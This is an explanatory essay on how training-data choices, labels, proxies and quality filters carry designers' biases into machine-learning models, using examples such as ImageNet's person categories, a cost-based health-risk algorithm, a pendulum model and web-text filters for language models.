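# Choosing training data without understanding the system: how designers' biases enter machine-learning models, and the case for adding mechanistic models

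## The claim and the ideas behind it

Machine learning is a way of building computer models from examples, called training data. A team that wants to predict which patients will fall ill, or which borrowers will repay, collects past cases with known outcomes instead of writing rules for the prediction. A computer then adjusts a general-purpose formula until its outputs come close to those outcomes. Once the fit is good enough, people use the formula on cases whose outcomes nobody knows yet.

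Before a machine-learning model can be trained, somebody has to decide what to measure, how to label it and which cases to include. Peter Coveney, a computational scientist at University College London, and Roger Highfield of the Science Museum in London wrote in *When We Can Trust Computers (and When We Can't)* (2020) that designers frequently choose their data "without any attempt to first try to understand the structural characteristics" of the system they are modelling. As a result, they argued, the finished model "strongly reflects the limitations or biases" of its creators. Structural understanding here means knowing which variables matter in a system, how they act on one another and where the system's behaviour changes.

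They give no figure for "frequently", so their claim that the habit is common rests on their own experience of the field. Their claim about its consequences is easier to check, since one can fit models to well-chosen and badly chosen data and compare the models.

Coveney and Highfield (2025) returned to the point in *AI needs physics more than physics needs AI*, which belongs to the 2025 volume of *Frontiers in Physics* but was published on 27 January 2026. They kept most of the sentence's wording, but it now concerned the choice of categories into which a model sorts things. Their example was ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs that was for years the standard test of image recognition. This change widens the claim, because a team can gather photographs carefully and still sort them into categories that make little sense. It also makes the claim harder to define. Understanding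 the structure of a chemical reaction means knowing at least some of its equations, but nobody has equations for what the people in a photograph are like. Coveney and Highfield themselves concede that physics-informed models may struggle in economics and social systems, where the governing laws are unknown. For ImageNet, understanding the system has to mean something more modest, such as knowing what a label means and whether a photograph can show it.

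### From "the end of theory" to "big theory"

The argument began as a reply to a magazine essay. In *The End of Theory*, Chris Anderson, then editor in chief of *Wired*, proposed that very large datasets were making the usual scientific procedure (suppose a mechanism, model it, test the model) obsolete. "Correlation is enough," he wrote in the June 2008 essay (Anderson, 2008). His main example was Google, whose search engine ranked pages by the statistics of incoming links, so its engineers didn't need to know why one page was better than another. His second example was the geneticist Craig Venter, who had sequenced DNA in bulk from sea water and air. Venter inferred thousands of new species from sequences unlike any on record, while knowing almost nothing about how the organisms looked or lived.

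Anderson also quoted Peter Norvig, then Google's research director, as saying that one could increasingly succeed without models. In *All we want are the facts, ma'am*, Norvig replied that he had never said this and disagreed with it. He reports that when he raised the essay with Anderson that summer, Anderson told him, "I was going for a reaction". Norvig's view is a more serious challenge to Coveney and Highfield than Anderson's. He argued that in messy domains full of people, nobody should expect a law as short as F = ma, and a complicated model estimated from large amounts of data may be the best available. But he insisted that such a model still rests on theory. For example, if a coin lands heads 513 times in 1,000, predicting about half heads from now on requires assuming that the future will resemble the past and that the price of gold doesn't affect the coin.

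Coveney, Dougherty and Highfield (2016), in *Big data need big theory too*, answered Anderson's essay. (Edward Dougherty works on bioinformatics at Texas A&M University.) They objected that machine-learning methods, however elaborate, fit curves to existing data, and so may do well between the cases in the data but badly beyond them. They wanted researchers to use theory early, to help decide which data are worth collecting. Their example was the search for the Higgs boson, in which physicists needed petabytes of data from the collider at CERN but knew from theory what to look for.

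One of their examples partly weakens their case. In the 1990s Coveney used neural networks to predict, from the infrared spectrum of a cement powder, how long a slurry made with it would take to thicken. The method worked well enough to become a commercial product. He and his co-authors object that it brought him no closer to understanding the mechanism, and so didn't help in designing new materials. But it was enough for customers who only needed to know the thickening time.

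The 2020 article extended the argument from big data to machine learning in general and explicitly blamed designers' choices. In *Artificial Intelligence Must Be Made More Scientific* (2024), Coveney and Highfield added that AI in research often lacks reproducibility, transparency, objectivity and mechanistic understanding. By the 2026 publication, they had named their remedy "Big AI", which combines physical theory with machine learning.

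### Fitting a function and writing down a mechanism

Hellström, Dignum and Bensch (2020), in *Bias in Machine Learning*, set out what happens when a computer learns from labelled examples. Each case i comes with a list of features, xᵢ, and an answer, yᵢ. For a loan application the features might be income and credit history, and the answer 1 for "approve" or 0 for "refuse". The designer picks a family of functions, Ω, which could be all straight lines, or everything that a neural network of a certain size can compute. Training is a search through Ω for the function f with the smallest total error on the training data. The usual measure of error is

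L(f) = Σ (f(xᵢ) − yᵢ)²,

the sum of the squared gaps between the model's outputs and the recorded answers. A set of numerical weights picks out each function in the family, so in practice the computer adjusts weights. A large neural network has billions of them, and a single weight seldom corresponds to anything one could point to in the world.

A data-driven model has a general form, and its behaviour comes almost entirely from its training data. A mechanistic model states, usually in equations, how the parts of a system produce its behaviour. An epidemiologist who writes that new infections rise with the number of sick people multiplied by the number of people still susceptible has begun to build one. Mechanistic models need data too, in this case to set the rate of infection, but that rate describes a real process, so the epidemiologist can ask what would happen if it halved. The review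 *From Mechanistic Models to AI Synergy* describes the drawbacks of both kinds. A mechanistic model takes a long time to build and is hard to fit to the large amounts of data that modern laboratories produce. Deep learning (machine learning with many-layered neural networks) needs much less guidance from people, but it depends on large labelled datasets, and its predictions seldom come with an explanation. A hybrid model combines mechanistic and data-driven parts.

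### Three meanings of "bias"

When Coveney and Highfield write of creators' "biases", the word could mean any of three things, and the wider debate often runs them together.

Selection bias is a systematic difference between the cases in a dataset and the cases the designer wants the model to handle. Hellström and colleagues, who prefer the term sampling bias, give the example of snowmobile photographs. If every photograph contains snow, a program may learn to detect the snow instead of the snowmobile, and it will then miss a snowmobile indoors. Snow is a shortcut, a feature that predicts the answer in the dataset but has no stable link to it in the world.

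Inductive bias is a learning method's preference for some explanations over others that fit the data equally well. A designer who allows only straight lines imposes a strong one. Hellström and colleagues trace the idea to a 1980 paper by the computer scientist Tom Mitchell on the need for biases in learning. Biases are needed because a computer choosing from too large a family of functions fits the accidents of the sample along with the pattern, and then predicts new cases poorly. If the family is too small, the computer misses the pattern as well.

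Social bias is a systematic difference in how a model treats groups of people, and *Survey of Social Bias in Vision-Language Models* (2023) notes that the word "bias" usually implies unfairness. Selection bias can cause it. Coveney and Highfield mention face-recognition systems that failed for people from ethnic minorities because lighter-skinned faces dominated the training sets. Social bias can also arise when the sample is representative. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) distinguishes representation bias, where the data misrepresent the population, from historical bias, where the data accurately record an attribute that depends on someone's sex or race and in principle should not. For example, if a bank's officers unfairly turned down one group, a model trained on every loan decision the bank ever made will do the same, even though no decisions are missing from the sample.

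The three can even work against each other. Hellström and colleagues describe how a designer can require that a loan model make errors equally often for two groups and search only among functions that meet this requirement. This shrinks the family Ω, which adds inductive bias to reduce social bias.

Coveney and Highfield's remedy could therefore address some biases better than others. Knowing how a system works helps a designer choose representative cases and a suitable family of functions. It helps much less with historical bias, because calling a bank's past lending unfair requires a judgement about how the world should be, which an accurate account of the bank's behaviour can't provide.

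### What the data leave open

Infinitely many functions fit any dataset perfectly, as Hellström and colleagues point out. A line of algebra shows why. Let f be a function of one variable that passes through all the measured points x₁, x₂, …, x_N, and add to it the term

c (x − x₁)(x − x₂) … (x − x_N).

The term is zero at every measured point, so the new function fits as well as f did, whatever c is. At any other value of x, we can choose c to get any prediction. More measurements add factors to the product, but we can still do this at every unmeasured point.

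Something besides the data must therefore narrow the choice, usually an assumption of smoothness. Suppose the quantity of interest never changes by more than K for each unit of x. Its value at any point is then within K × d of the value at the nearest measured point, where d is the distance between the two points. In interpolation, which is prediction between measured points, d is small if the points are dense, and further measurements make it smaller. In extrapolation, which is prediction outside the range of the training data, d grows with distance from that range, and extra points inside the range do not reduce it. A designer may also extrapolate without noticing when conditions change between gathering the data and using the model, a change that practitioners call distribution shift.

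Interpolation is only as reliable as the assumption about K. Coveney and colleagues picture a system's behaviour as a landscape, with two variables as the map coordinates and some property of the system as the height. Where the slopes are gentle, a modest number of measurements is enough. On jagged ground K is enormous, and a model would need impractically dense data. The worst case is a golf course, flat nearly everywhere, where measurements at random places are unlikely to find the holes. The number of measurements needed also grows exponentially with the number of variables. Measuring every combination of ten values per variable takes 100 measurements for two variables and 10²⁰ for twenty.

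They judge extrapolation unreliable on all these landscapes. That is slightly too strong, since a straight line fitted to a straight relation will extrapolate well. But data from inside the range may not show whether the relation stays straight outside it.

Coveney and Highfield also criticize reliance on sheer quantity, arguing that false correlations multiply faster than true ones as datasets grow. This is true when datasets gain more variables. A thousand unrelated variables form 499,500 pairs, and a statistical test with a 5% false-positive rate will flag about 25,000 of them as correlated. Adding more cases of the same variables doesn't have the same effect, because chance correlations shrink as cases accumulate. In the 2020 article, Coveney and Highfield similarly expect bigger and better-designed studies to remove most false correlations.

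### The no-free-lunch theorem

In the 1990s David Wolpert and others proved results about how far any learning method can get without assumptions. Sterkenburg and Grünwald (2021), in *The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning*, explain them with bowls of oatmeal. A bowl is hot or cold, bright or dull, smelly or not, so there are eight kinds. Someone tastes six kinds and has to predict whether each of the other two is tasty. There are four possible cases: both are tasty, neither is, only the first is, or only the second is. Any prediction is wholly right in one case, half right in two and wholly wrong in one. Averaged over the four cases, every method scores 50%, so a method that continues the pattern in the six tasted bowls does no better than one that reverses it.

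The average gives the four cases equal weight, which assumes that six tasted bowls carry no information about the other two. In such a world nobody could learn anything, including experts. The result therefore doesn't show that all learning methods are equally good, or that nobody can design a successful one without expert knowledge of the subject, although people have drawn both conclusions. Sterkenburg and Grünwald argue that Wolpert never justified the equal weights, and they keep a weaker claim that doesn't need them: for every method that works from data alone, there is a situation in which it performs badly and some other method performs well.

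So every data-only method needs an inductive bias that suits the problem, but whether the bias must also come from the science of that problem is disputed. Coveney and Highfield want the assumptions to come from knowledge of the system. Lattimore and Hutter (2011), in *No Free Lunch versus Occam's Razor in Supervised Learning*, argue that a single general preference, roughly for patterns that a short computer program could generate, would succeed in every interesting domain. Opponents of Coveney and Highfield would settle for broad assumptions and a great deal of data, and some hold that enough scale makes specific theory unnecessary.

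### A pendulum

A designer wants to model the period of a pendulum, the time it takes to swing out and back. The pendulum is a weight on a light rod 1 metre long. The designer times a few hundred swings, all starting less than 10 degrees from the vertical, perhaps because small swings are easy to time. Within that range the size of the swing, its amplitude, hardly affects the period. At 10 degrees the period is 0.19% longer than for the tiniest swing, a difference of 4 thousandths of a second, which is too small to notice with a stopwatch. The designer sensibly leaves amplitude out. Because the length is fixed too, the model has no inputs that vary, and it predicts 2.01 seconds every time.

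| Release angle | Model's prediction | True period | How much longer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10° | 2.01 s | 2.01 s | 0.2% |
| 30° | 2.01 s | 2.04 s | 1.7% |
| 60° | 2.01 s | 2.15 s | 7.3% |
| 90° | 2.01 s | 2.37 s | 18% |
| 150° | 2.01 s | 3.54 s | 76% |

More small swings would not reveal the error, because even a million of them would only give a more exact estimate of the same average. The usual check is a held-out test, in which the designer sets some examples aside before training and tests the model on them afterwards. This would not reveal the error either, because those swings also start below 10 degrees, so the model passes.

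The mechanism shows what went wrong. If friction is negligible, Newton's laws give the angle θ of the rod as

d²θ/dt² = −(g/L) sin θ,

where L is the length of the rod and g the acceleration due to gravity. For small angles, measured in radians, sin θ is almost equal to θ. Put θ in its place and the period comes out as 2π√(L/g), or 2.01 seconds, for swings of every size. At 10 degrees the replacement is off by half a per cent. At 90 degrees sin θ is 36% smaller than θ, so gravity pulls the weight back much less strongly than the simple formula supposes, and the swing takes longer. Anyone who had this equation would know before timing a single swing that amplitude matters, and roughly where it starts to matter.

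Recording the amplitude would help, but it would not be enough. Suppose the designer records it, uses an accurate electronic timer, and sees the period increase slightly between 0 and 10 degrees. Either a straight line or a curve that rises with the square of the angle could describe the increase, because the best line stays within half a millisecond of the curve throughout that range. At 90 degrees, though, the curve gives 2.32 seconds and the line 2.04, and both are shorter than the true period.

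Broad sampling can substitute for theory where it is easy to vary everything that might matter. A designer who knew no mechanics but recorded the amplitude and timed swings from every angle up to 90 degrees would have learned how the period depends on amplitude well enough without Newton. However, the period grows without limit as the starting point nears the upright position. It is 3.54 seconds at 150 degrees and about 7.8 seconds at 179, and data that stopped at 150 would give little warning of that growth.

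### Where the designer's choices enter

The pendulum's designer went wrong in two places, by timing only small swings and by leaving out a variable. Hellström and colleagues, who call choices about a model's inputs and outputs a source of "specification bias", find openings for human choice all along the way from the world to the finished model. In roughly the order in which a team meets them, the choices are these:

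- What the model should predict, in what categories, and who or what supplies the labels. The period of a pendulum is exactly what the designer wants to know. More often the thing itself is out of reach, and the team uses a proxy, a measurable quantity that takes its place.
- Which features to record, and with what instruments.
- Which cases to include and which to throw away.
- Which experiments to run next, where each new case costs time or money.
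- Which family of functions to search, which measure of error to minimise, and the many settings of the training procedure that someone has to fix by hand.
- What the model must pass before anyone relies on it: a held-out test, or external validation on data that other people gathered, or that come from another place or a later time.
- Whether to write any of the mechanism into the model, and how much.

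## Defining the target: categories, proxies and quality filters

Enni and Assent (2021) point out in *Learning by Design* that "detecting objects in images" is too vague an aim for a machine-learning project, because it leaves open which objects, in which images, and for what purpose. A team settles these questions by recording an answer yᵢ for each training case. Training reduces an error, L(f), which reflects the team's aim only through these answers. If the answers differ systematically from what the team wanted to know, better training brings the model closer to the wrong target.

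### ImageNet's categories of people

The team that built the ImageNet photograph collection in 2009 took its categories from WordNet, a database of English that psychologists and linguists at Princeton had been compiling since 1985. WordNet groups nouns into sets of synonyms and arranges the sets in a hierarchy, so that a coffee table is a kind of table. For each set, the team downloaded pictures from search engines and paid online workers to pick out the ones that matched. The collection grew to 14 million images in about 22,000 categories, 2,832 of which were kinds of person.

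ImageNet took its categories from WordNet, which was a sensible source of nouns, but WordNet's compilers had no reason to consider whether a noun described something visible. The categories included "policyholder" and "great-niece", which nobody can identify from a photograph. WordNet also contained slurs, and the ImageNet team removed only those that its definitions marked as offensive.

Yang, Qinami and colleagues (2019) reviewed all of ImageNet's person categories in *Towards Fairer Datasets* and presented the results at a conference in January 2020. Two of them, Li Fei-Fei and Jia Deng, had helped to create ImageNet. Twelve graduate students first flagged every label that was offensive or could offend if applied carelessly. According to The Art Newspaper (2019), they marked 438 labels as offensive and 1,155 as "sensitive". Online workers then rated the remaining 1,239 from 1 to 5 on how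 easily each word brings a picture to mind. The team recommended training only on labels that averaged at least 4.

| Person categories | Number | Images |
|---|---|---|
| Offensive or sensitive | 1,593 | 600,040 |
| Inoffensive but hard to picture | 1,081 | 443,547 |
| Inoffensive and easy to picture | 158 | 133,697 |

Search engines return images for almost any word, so even categories with no visible meaning ended up with photographs. Yang and colleagues found that the photographs for "Bahamian" mostly showed people in traditional costume, which Bahamians wear only on special occasions. Search engines tended to return the most distinctive pictures, and workers agreed most readily on those. A model trained on them would probably learn to recognise the costume.

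Accuracy is only a weak sign of this problem. Yang and colleagues trained a standard neural network to sort photographs into 143 of the inoffensive categories, and it was right 63.8% of the time on the easily pictured ones and 53.0% on the rest. People rated "ancient", meaning a person who lived in ancient times, only 2.5 for how easily they could picture it, yet the network recognised it 89% of the time. Many of its photographs showed ancient artefacts, which are easy to tell from pictures of living people. The test photographs came from the same searches as the training ones, so the test could not expose the mistake.

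The ratings were an imperfect remedy. "Daughter" got the top rating of 5, although a photograph can show little about a daughter except that she is female. Perhaps raters with daughters pictured their own.

ImageNet's maintainers had stopped offering the full dataset for download in January 2019. In March 2021 ImageNet (2021) announced the removal of 2,702 person categories, slightly more than the 2,674 that the audit's figures imply. The change did not affect the 1,000 categories of the ImageNet challenge, which most researchers use and which include only three kinds of person (scuba diver, bridegroom and baseball player). So most models trained on ImageNet were not trained on the labels that made it notorious. Coveney and Highfield's example fairly illustrates how people adopt categories without asking what a picture can show. But the audit counted bad labels and did not measure the harm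 they did in use.

### What image models learned from a yes-or-no question

The 1,000 challenge categories had a different problem, caused by the question workers had to answer. For the category "whippet", a worker saw a grid of pictures returned by a search for whippets and clicked every picture that contained one, without seeing the other 999 categories or having to choose between them. Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2020) explain in *From ImageNet to Image Classification* that ImageNet has 24 breeds of terrier, and someone who doesn't know that will often accept the wrong terrier, so the search engine's guess becomes the label. If a picture shows several things, the label is whichever one somebody happened to search for.

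Tsipras and colleagues took 10,000 ImageNet pictures and asked new workers to choose among several plausible labels. Of these pictures, 2,156 contained objects from two or more categories, and in 650 of those, most workers thought the main object was not the one ImageNet had labeled. The researchers also repeated ImageNet's original yes-or-no question with other labels. For nearly 40% of the pictures, workers accepted some other label at least as often as ImageNet's.

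When people disagreed with ImageNet about a picture's main object, image models still gave ImageNet's answer far more often than if they had picked one of the objects at random. For example, in pictures labelled "pickelhaube", a spiked German helmet, people tended to name the military uniform as the main object, but the models answered "pickelhaube". Tsipras and colleagues suspect that the models had learned a quirk of the dataset, in which pictures labelled as the helmet often include a uniform but pictures labelled as the uniform seldom include the helmet. Learning this quirk raises a model's ImageNet score but may be useless anywhere else. Beyer, Hénaff and colleagues (2020) likewise concluded in *Are we done with ImageNet?* that some of the reported progress on ImageNet came from fitting the quirks of its labelling procedure.

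The same labels could also make models look worse than they were. Accuracy was roughly 10% lower on pictures with several objects, and the gap almost disappeared when Tsipras and colleagues counted the name of any object in the picture as correct.

Researchers are still correcting ImageNet's labels because ImageNet scores remain the most widely reported measure in image recognition. In *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever*, Volkov, Kisel and colleagues (2026) checked all 50,000 images in the validation set, which researchers use to test their models. About 12% of the labels were wrong, a third of the images contained objects from several categories, and 3.8% contained nothing from any category. One picture labelled "Saharan horned viper" showed a sidewinder, an American snake that looks almost the same. The team confirmed this by tracing the photograph to a wildlife biologist in Utah.

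With the new labels, models trained on ImageNet gained at most 1.2% in accuracy, while general-purpose models that handle both text and images gained 5 to 6%. One likely reason is that the ImageNet-trained models had learned some of the errors in the old labels, and answers that repeated those errors were no longer scored as correct.

Wrong labels also undermine a popular way of making tests harder, keeping only the pictures that current models get wrong. Guo (2026), in *Hard or Mislabeled?*, ran 66 ImageNet-trained classifiers on the validation set and found 1,892 pictures that all of them got wrong. Of these, 61% had a wrong label, against 11.1% of the whole set. Only 11% were correctly labelled pictures of a single object, the kind that the builder of a hard test wants. ImageNet-A, for which people selected clear pictures after the filtering, has about the usual share of wrong labels.

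Coveney and Highfield want designers to understand the system first, but with labels they can do so only partly. Volkov and colleagues started from a published analysis of ImageNet's faults and trained their own annotators, expecting to write the rules in advance. The annotators kept meeting cases that no rule covered, such as toy guns and faces in mirrors, so the team had to keep revising its definitions. For *Designing Data*, Hopkins, Hohman and colleagues (2023) interviewed 24 people at a large technology company, who similarly found it hard to know beforehand which characteristics of their data would matter. They recommend writing down expectations before collecting data, then checking the data against them as it arrives.

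Aleksander Madry, who worked on the Tsipras study, raised a broader objection in Communications of the ACM. Discussing artificial training data, he asked why anyone who already had a model of the world would bother with machine learning. That is a good question for anyone who wants a full theory before the first measurement, but defining a label usually takes much less than a full theory. To label the snake correctly, for example, the annotators needed to know where it was photographed.

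### Cost in place of need

A photograph usually shows the thing its label should name, even if only an expert can recognise it. Medical records have no entry for how much care a patient needs, so designers of health-care software have generally used the cost of the patient's care as a proxy.

Many US health systems run high-risk care management programmes, which give patients with complex needs extra nurses and appointments, and use commercial software to find suitable patients. *Dissecting Racial Bias in an Algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) studied one widely used product at a large academic hospital. The software used a year of a patient's insurance claims to predict their cost the following year, and its designers had left race out of the inputs. Patients above the 97th percentile of predicted cost qualified for the programme automatically, and doctors considered anyone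 above the 55th.

Cost is an understandable but flawed stand-in for need. Sick people cost more, insurers already record every dollar, and saving money was one of the programme's aims. But spending also depends on whether a sick person can get to a doctor, whether they trust the doctor, and what the doctor offers. Among patients with the same number of chronic illnesses, Black patients cost $1,801 a year less than White patients. Researchers had known for at least two decades that health systems spend less on equally sick Black patients.

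The software predicted costs about equally well for Black and White patients. In the top 5% of scores, Black patients cost an average of $35,541 the next year and White patients $34,059, so a test against the recorded target would have shown little wrong. Obermeyer and colleagues could compare the patients' health as well because they had medical records for 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients. At the threshold for automatic enrolment, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic illnesses and White patients 3.8.

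The study's best-known figure is that removing this disparity would raise the Black share of automatic enrolments from 17.7% to 46.5%. The researchers simulated this by swapping healthier White patients above the threshold for sicker Black patients below it until those at the margin were equally sick. Changing only the model's target would have a smaller effect. When the researchers trained new models, Black patients made up 14.1% of the highest-risk group if the model predicted total cost and 26.7% if it predicted active chronic illnesses. The illness model was less accurate at identifying costly patients, as those it picked accounted for 12.1% of all costs, compared with 16.5% for the cost model.

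Doctors, who made many of the final decisions, corrected little of this. Of the patients who enrolled, 19.2% were Black, compared with the 18.3% expected from choosing at random among patients with similar scores. According to Chicago Booth's *How Some Experiments Use Emails to Control for Systemic Bias*, the manufacturer confirmed the disparity in its own data on more than 3.5 million patients. It then worked with the researchers on a target that combined predicted cost with predicted illness. Obermeyer and colleagues report that this reduced the bias by 84%, measured by how many more chronic illnesses Black patients had than White patients with the same scores.

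Knowledge of the system would have helped here, although in this case that meant social science knowledge of how people come to receive medical care. With it, the designers could have foreseen that the relationship between cost and need differs by race. They would still have had to decide which of the two to predict, and that depends on the model's purpose, since cost is the right target for an insurer that only wants to forecast its bills.

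A faulty proxy also upsets the common advice to give a model every available feature and let training find the useful ones. Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel (2024), in *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink*, worked out when that advice fails. One of their examples is the risk scores that US judges consult when they decide whether to detain someone after an arrest. The judge wants to know about future crime, Y, but the records only show whether police arrested the person again. Take a model that makes the best possible prediction of re-arrest from age and past arrests. Now add the person's neighbourhood, and let D be the resulting change in the prediction. The mean squared error in predicting Y changes by

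E[D²] − 2E[D·Y],

where E stands for the average over everyone. The first term is never negative, so the neighbourhood helps only if D tends to be higher where Y is higher, and by enough to outweigh that term.

Suppose two people are the same age and have the same number of past arrests, but one lives in a more heavily policed neighbourhood. If crime hardly varies between neighbourhoods, that person has probably committed fewer offences, because each one was more likely to end in an arrest. But a model that includes neighbourhood raises its prediction for them, since police are more likely to arrest them again. Including neighbourhood therefore improves the prediction of arrests (D) and worsens the prediction of crime (Y).

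When a proxy differs from the truth only by random error, more features generally help, as the usual advice says. But it is hard to know whether the error is purely random. Nobody has a complete record of crimes, so Zanger-Tishler and colleagues had to simulate them, and a designer has to make an assumption about crime that can't be checked against the arrest data.

Researchers have since built tools to catch bad proxies earlier. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* describes one called *AEquity*, which compared possible targets in the same kind of health-care data and identified the less biased one using 1,024 patient records, 3% of those available. It can only compare recorded outcomes, so a person still has to think of measuring illness.

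### Outcomes that treatment has changed

In the mid-1990s, a US research project trained several kinds of model to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit the patients in most danger and treat the others at home. Medical records show whether a patient died about as clearly as they show anything, so this target would seem to need no proxy. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (2015), by Rich Caruana, who had worked on the project, and his colleagues, describes the results. The most accurate model was a neural network. Another model, made of readable rules, included a rule that asthma lowers a pneumonia patient's risk of dying.

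The rule was true of the records. Doctors regard asthma as a serious danger in pneumonia, so hospitals usually sent these patients straight to intensive care. The care worked so well that they died less often than other patients. A causal diagram, in which each arrow runs from a cause to its effect, separates the two routes from asthma to death:

```
              raises the risk
  asthma ─────────────────────────────> death
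     │                                    ^
     │ leads to                           │ lowers the risk
     └────────> intensive care ───────────┘
```

A model trained on the records learns the combined effect of both routes. A hospital deciding whom to send home needs to know the effect of the upper route alone, because a patient at home gets no intensive care. Suppose, with invented numbers, that pneumonia kills 10% of patients without asthma, that it would kill 20% of those with asthma under ordinary care, and that intensive care cuts that 20% risk by three quarters. If everyone with asthma gets intensive care, 5% of them die. The model correctly predicts 5%, but a hospital that sends them home because of that prediction exposes them to a 20% risk.

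More records from the same hospitals wouldn't solve this, because they would include hardly any patients with asthma who went without intensive care. A designer also couldn't work out the causal diagram from the data alone. Kusner and Loftus (2020) point out in *The Long Road to Fairer Algorithms* that different diagrams can produce identical data, so someone has to choose between them using experiments or expert knowledge.

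The team could have corrected for asthma, but it decided against using the neural network because the network might have contained similar patterns that nobody had noticed. In 2015 Caruana and colleagues proposed a model that adds up a separate contribution from each feature and from some pairs of features. Doctors can view each contribution as a graph, and change or remove it. On the pneumonia records, this model was about as accurate as less readable methods. It too had learned that asthma lowers the risk, and it had learned the same about a history of chest pain. The graphs show such patterns, but a doctor still has to recognise that they are wrong.

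Sublime (2024), in *The Return of Pseudosciences in Artificial Intelligence*, makes the broader objection that diagnostic models get causation backwards and leave out the mechanism, because they infer disease from symptoms when diseases cause symptoms. This goes too far as an objection to prediction. Doctors also infer disease from symptoms, and a correlation is enough to recognise a disease as long as nobody interferes with whatever produces the correlation. The asthma rule was dangerous because hospitals meant to change patients' treatment based on it.

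Checking a model once it is in use may not reveal the danger either. Van Amsterdam and colleagues (2025), in *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies*, describe doctors who withhold a treatment from patients for whom a model predicts poor survival. If the treatment would have helped those patients, they die sooner without it, as the model predicted, and the model looks accurate.

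### Scoring web pages for quality

Language models learn by predicting the next word of a text. The right answer is whatever the writer wrote, so no one has to label it, but developers still define the target by choosing the texts. Much of the text comes from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages that includes a lot of advertising and junk, so developers filter it.

OpenAI described an influential filter in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), which introduced GPT-3. It worked like this:

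1. The developers chose examples of good text: Wikipedia, books, and web pages that Reddit users had linked to and voted for.
2. They trained a simple classifier to tell these examples from ordinary Common Crawl pages by the words they contain.
3. The classifier gave every page in the archive a score s between 0 and 1, according to how closely its words resembled those of the good examples.
4. A random draw decided whether each page stayed. With OpenAI's settings, the chance of keeping a page was (2 − s)⁻⁹, which is 42% for a score of 0.9, under 3% for a score of 0.5 and 0.2% for a score of 0.

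Filtering reduced the archive from 45 terabytes of compressed text to 570 gigabytes. The classifier measured "quality" as resemblance to the examples in step 1, with no information about whether a page was true or useful.

In *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?*, Gururangan, Card and colleagues (2022) examined whose writing such a filter keeps. They built a copy of it and scored articles from high-school newspapers across the United States. School newspapers make a good test because their writers are of similar age and do similar work, and public statistics describe the places where they live. Articles from larger schools, in richer, better-educated and more urban areas, tended to score higher. The scores did not correspond to the factual reliability of news sources or to literary prizes. The developers had not known who writes the kind of text they chose as their example of quality.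 The study did not measure how a language model changes when the lower-scoring articles are left out of its training data.

Developers have since changed the examples. To build the FineWeb-Edu dataset, Penedo and colleagues (2024), in *The FineWeb Datasets*, had a language model grade about 460,000 web pages from 0 to 5 for educational value. They then trained a small classifier to imitate the grades and kept the pages that scored at least 3, discarding more than 90% of the text. Li, Fang and colleagues (2024), in *DataComp-LM*, used as their examples answers to instructions, most of them written by AI, and popular posts from a Reddit forum where people explain things in simple terms. They kept the top tenth of pages.

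Developers can reply that they no longer rely on anyone's taste. They train a small language model on the text each candidate filter selects, then adopt the filter whose model does best on a set of tests. Li and colleagues found that people's judgements of quality were a poor guide to which pages were useful for training. Penedo and colleagues' filter raised accuracy from 33% to 37% on MMLU, a set of exam questions in 57 subjects, and from 46% to 57% on ARC, a set of school science questions.

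Both of those tests, however, resemble schoolwork, as does the text the filter selects. Allal and colleagues (2025), who combined the two datasets to train a small language model called SmolLM2, found that models trained on FineWeb-Edu did better on MMLU and ARC, while models trained on the DataComp-LM selection did better on two tests of everyday common sense. The team mixed the datasets 60 to 40. A team that had looked at only one pair of tests would have chosen one filter. None of these tests measures how well a model handles the writing of students at a small rural school, so a filter could discard all of that writing without lowering the scores.

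Audits of newer filters have found related side effects. Lucy and colleagues (2024), in *AboutMe*, ran ten filters on web pages where 10.3 million website owners describe themselves. Some of the quality classifiers selected by topic, and some filters meant to keep all English text missed English from certain parts of the world. Nait Saada and colleagues (2025), in *The Data-Quality Illusion*, tested the idea of quality more directly. If a filter selects text as good as its examples of good text, a model trained on the selected text should become better at predicting those examples. Filtering improved scores on the usual tests but did not necessarily improve prediction of the examples, partly because the filter would also throw out some of them.

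Developers can hardly drop filters altogether, given what the raw archive contains. Fabi and Hagendorff (2022) argue in *Why we need biased AI* that no selection of training data is neutral, and that developers should deliberately favour material with ethically desirable traits. That would make the choice explicit, but someone would still have to decide which traits count. A more limited correction is already in use for Olmo 3, a language model that the Allen Institute for AI released with its training data in November 2025. Its developers sort web pages by topic before ranking them by quality. This lets them set the balance of topics themselves, whereas ranking all pages by a single quality score would have set it without anyone noticing.

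## Choosing which cases to include

Once a team has decided what to predict, it needs cases, but it rarely gets a random sample. A hospital has records only of people who came to it, a survey has answers only from people who replied, and developers train a language model only on web pages that passed their filters.

Let S = 1 mark a case that enters the dataset. For cases with features x, the designer wants p(y | x), the probability of each answer y among all the cases the model is meant for. A computer can only learn p(y | x, S = 1), the probability among the cases that got in. Bayes' rule connects them:

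p(y | x, S = 1) = p(y | x) × p(S = 1 | x, y) / p(S = 1 | x).

The fraction compares the chance of inclusion for cases with given features and the answer y to the chance for all cases with those features. If it equals 1 for every y, the dataset contains the right relation between features and answers. Otherwise the model learns a wrong relation, and with more cases from the same source it only learns that relation more exactly.

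### Selection on recorded features

Suppose a clinic wants to predict an illness in a region where half the people live in the countryside. Its offices are in town, so only 100 of its 1,000 records come from rural patients. Suppose also that within each group, sick people were no more likely than healthy ones to end up in the records. The designer can then repair the sample by giving each case the weight

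w(x) = p(x) / p(x | S = 1),

which is the group's share of the target population divided by its share of the sample. Rural patients get a weight of 0.5/0.1 = 5 and town patients 0.5/0.9, or about 0.56. If the illness affects 30% of rural people and 10% of townspeople, the raw records put the region's rate at 12%, and the weighted records give the correct 20%. To train a model, the designer multiplies each case's squared error by its weight.

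Weighting reduces precision, because 100 patients now represent half the region. A formula by the statistician Leslie Kish estimates this loss by dividing the square of the total weight by the sum of the squared weights. Here it gives 360, so the 1,000 weighted records are about as informative as 360 evenly chosen ones. *Nonprobability Samples for Small Area Estimation* (2026), a review of methods for samples not drawn at random, notes that Kish's formula ignores any selection bias that remains after weighting.

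If the clinic has no rural records, weighting cannot help, because there are none to weight. The pendulum's designer had the same problem. The timings of small swings were accurate, but no weighting of them could replace the timing of a swing from 90 degrees.

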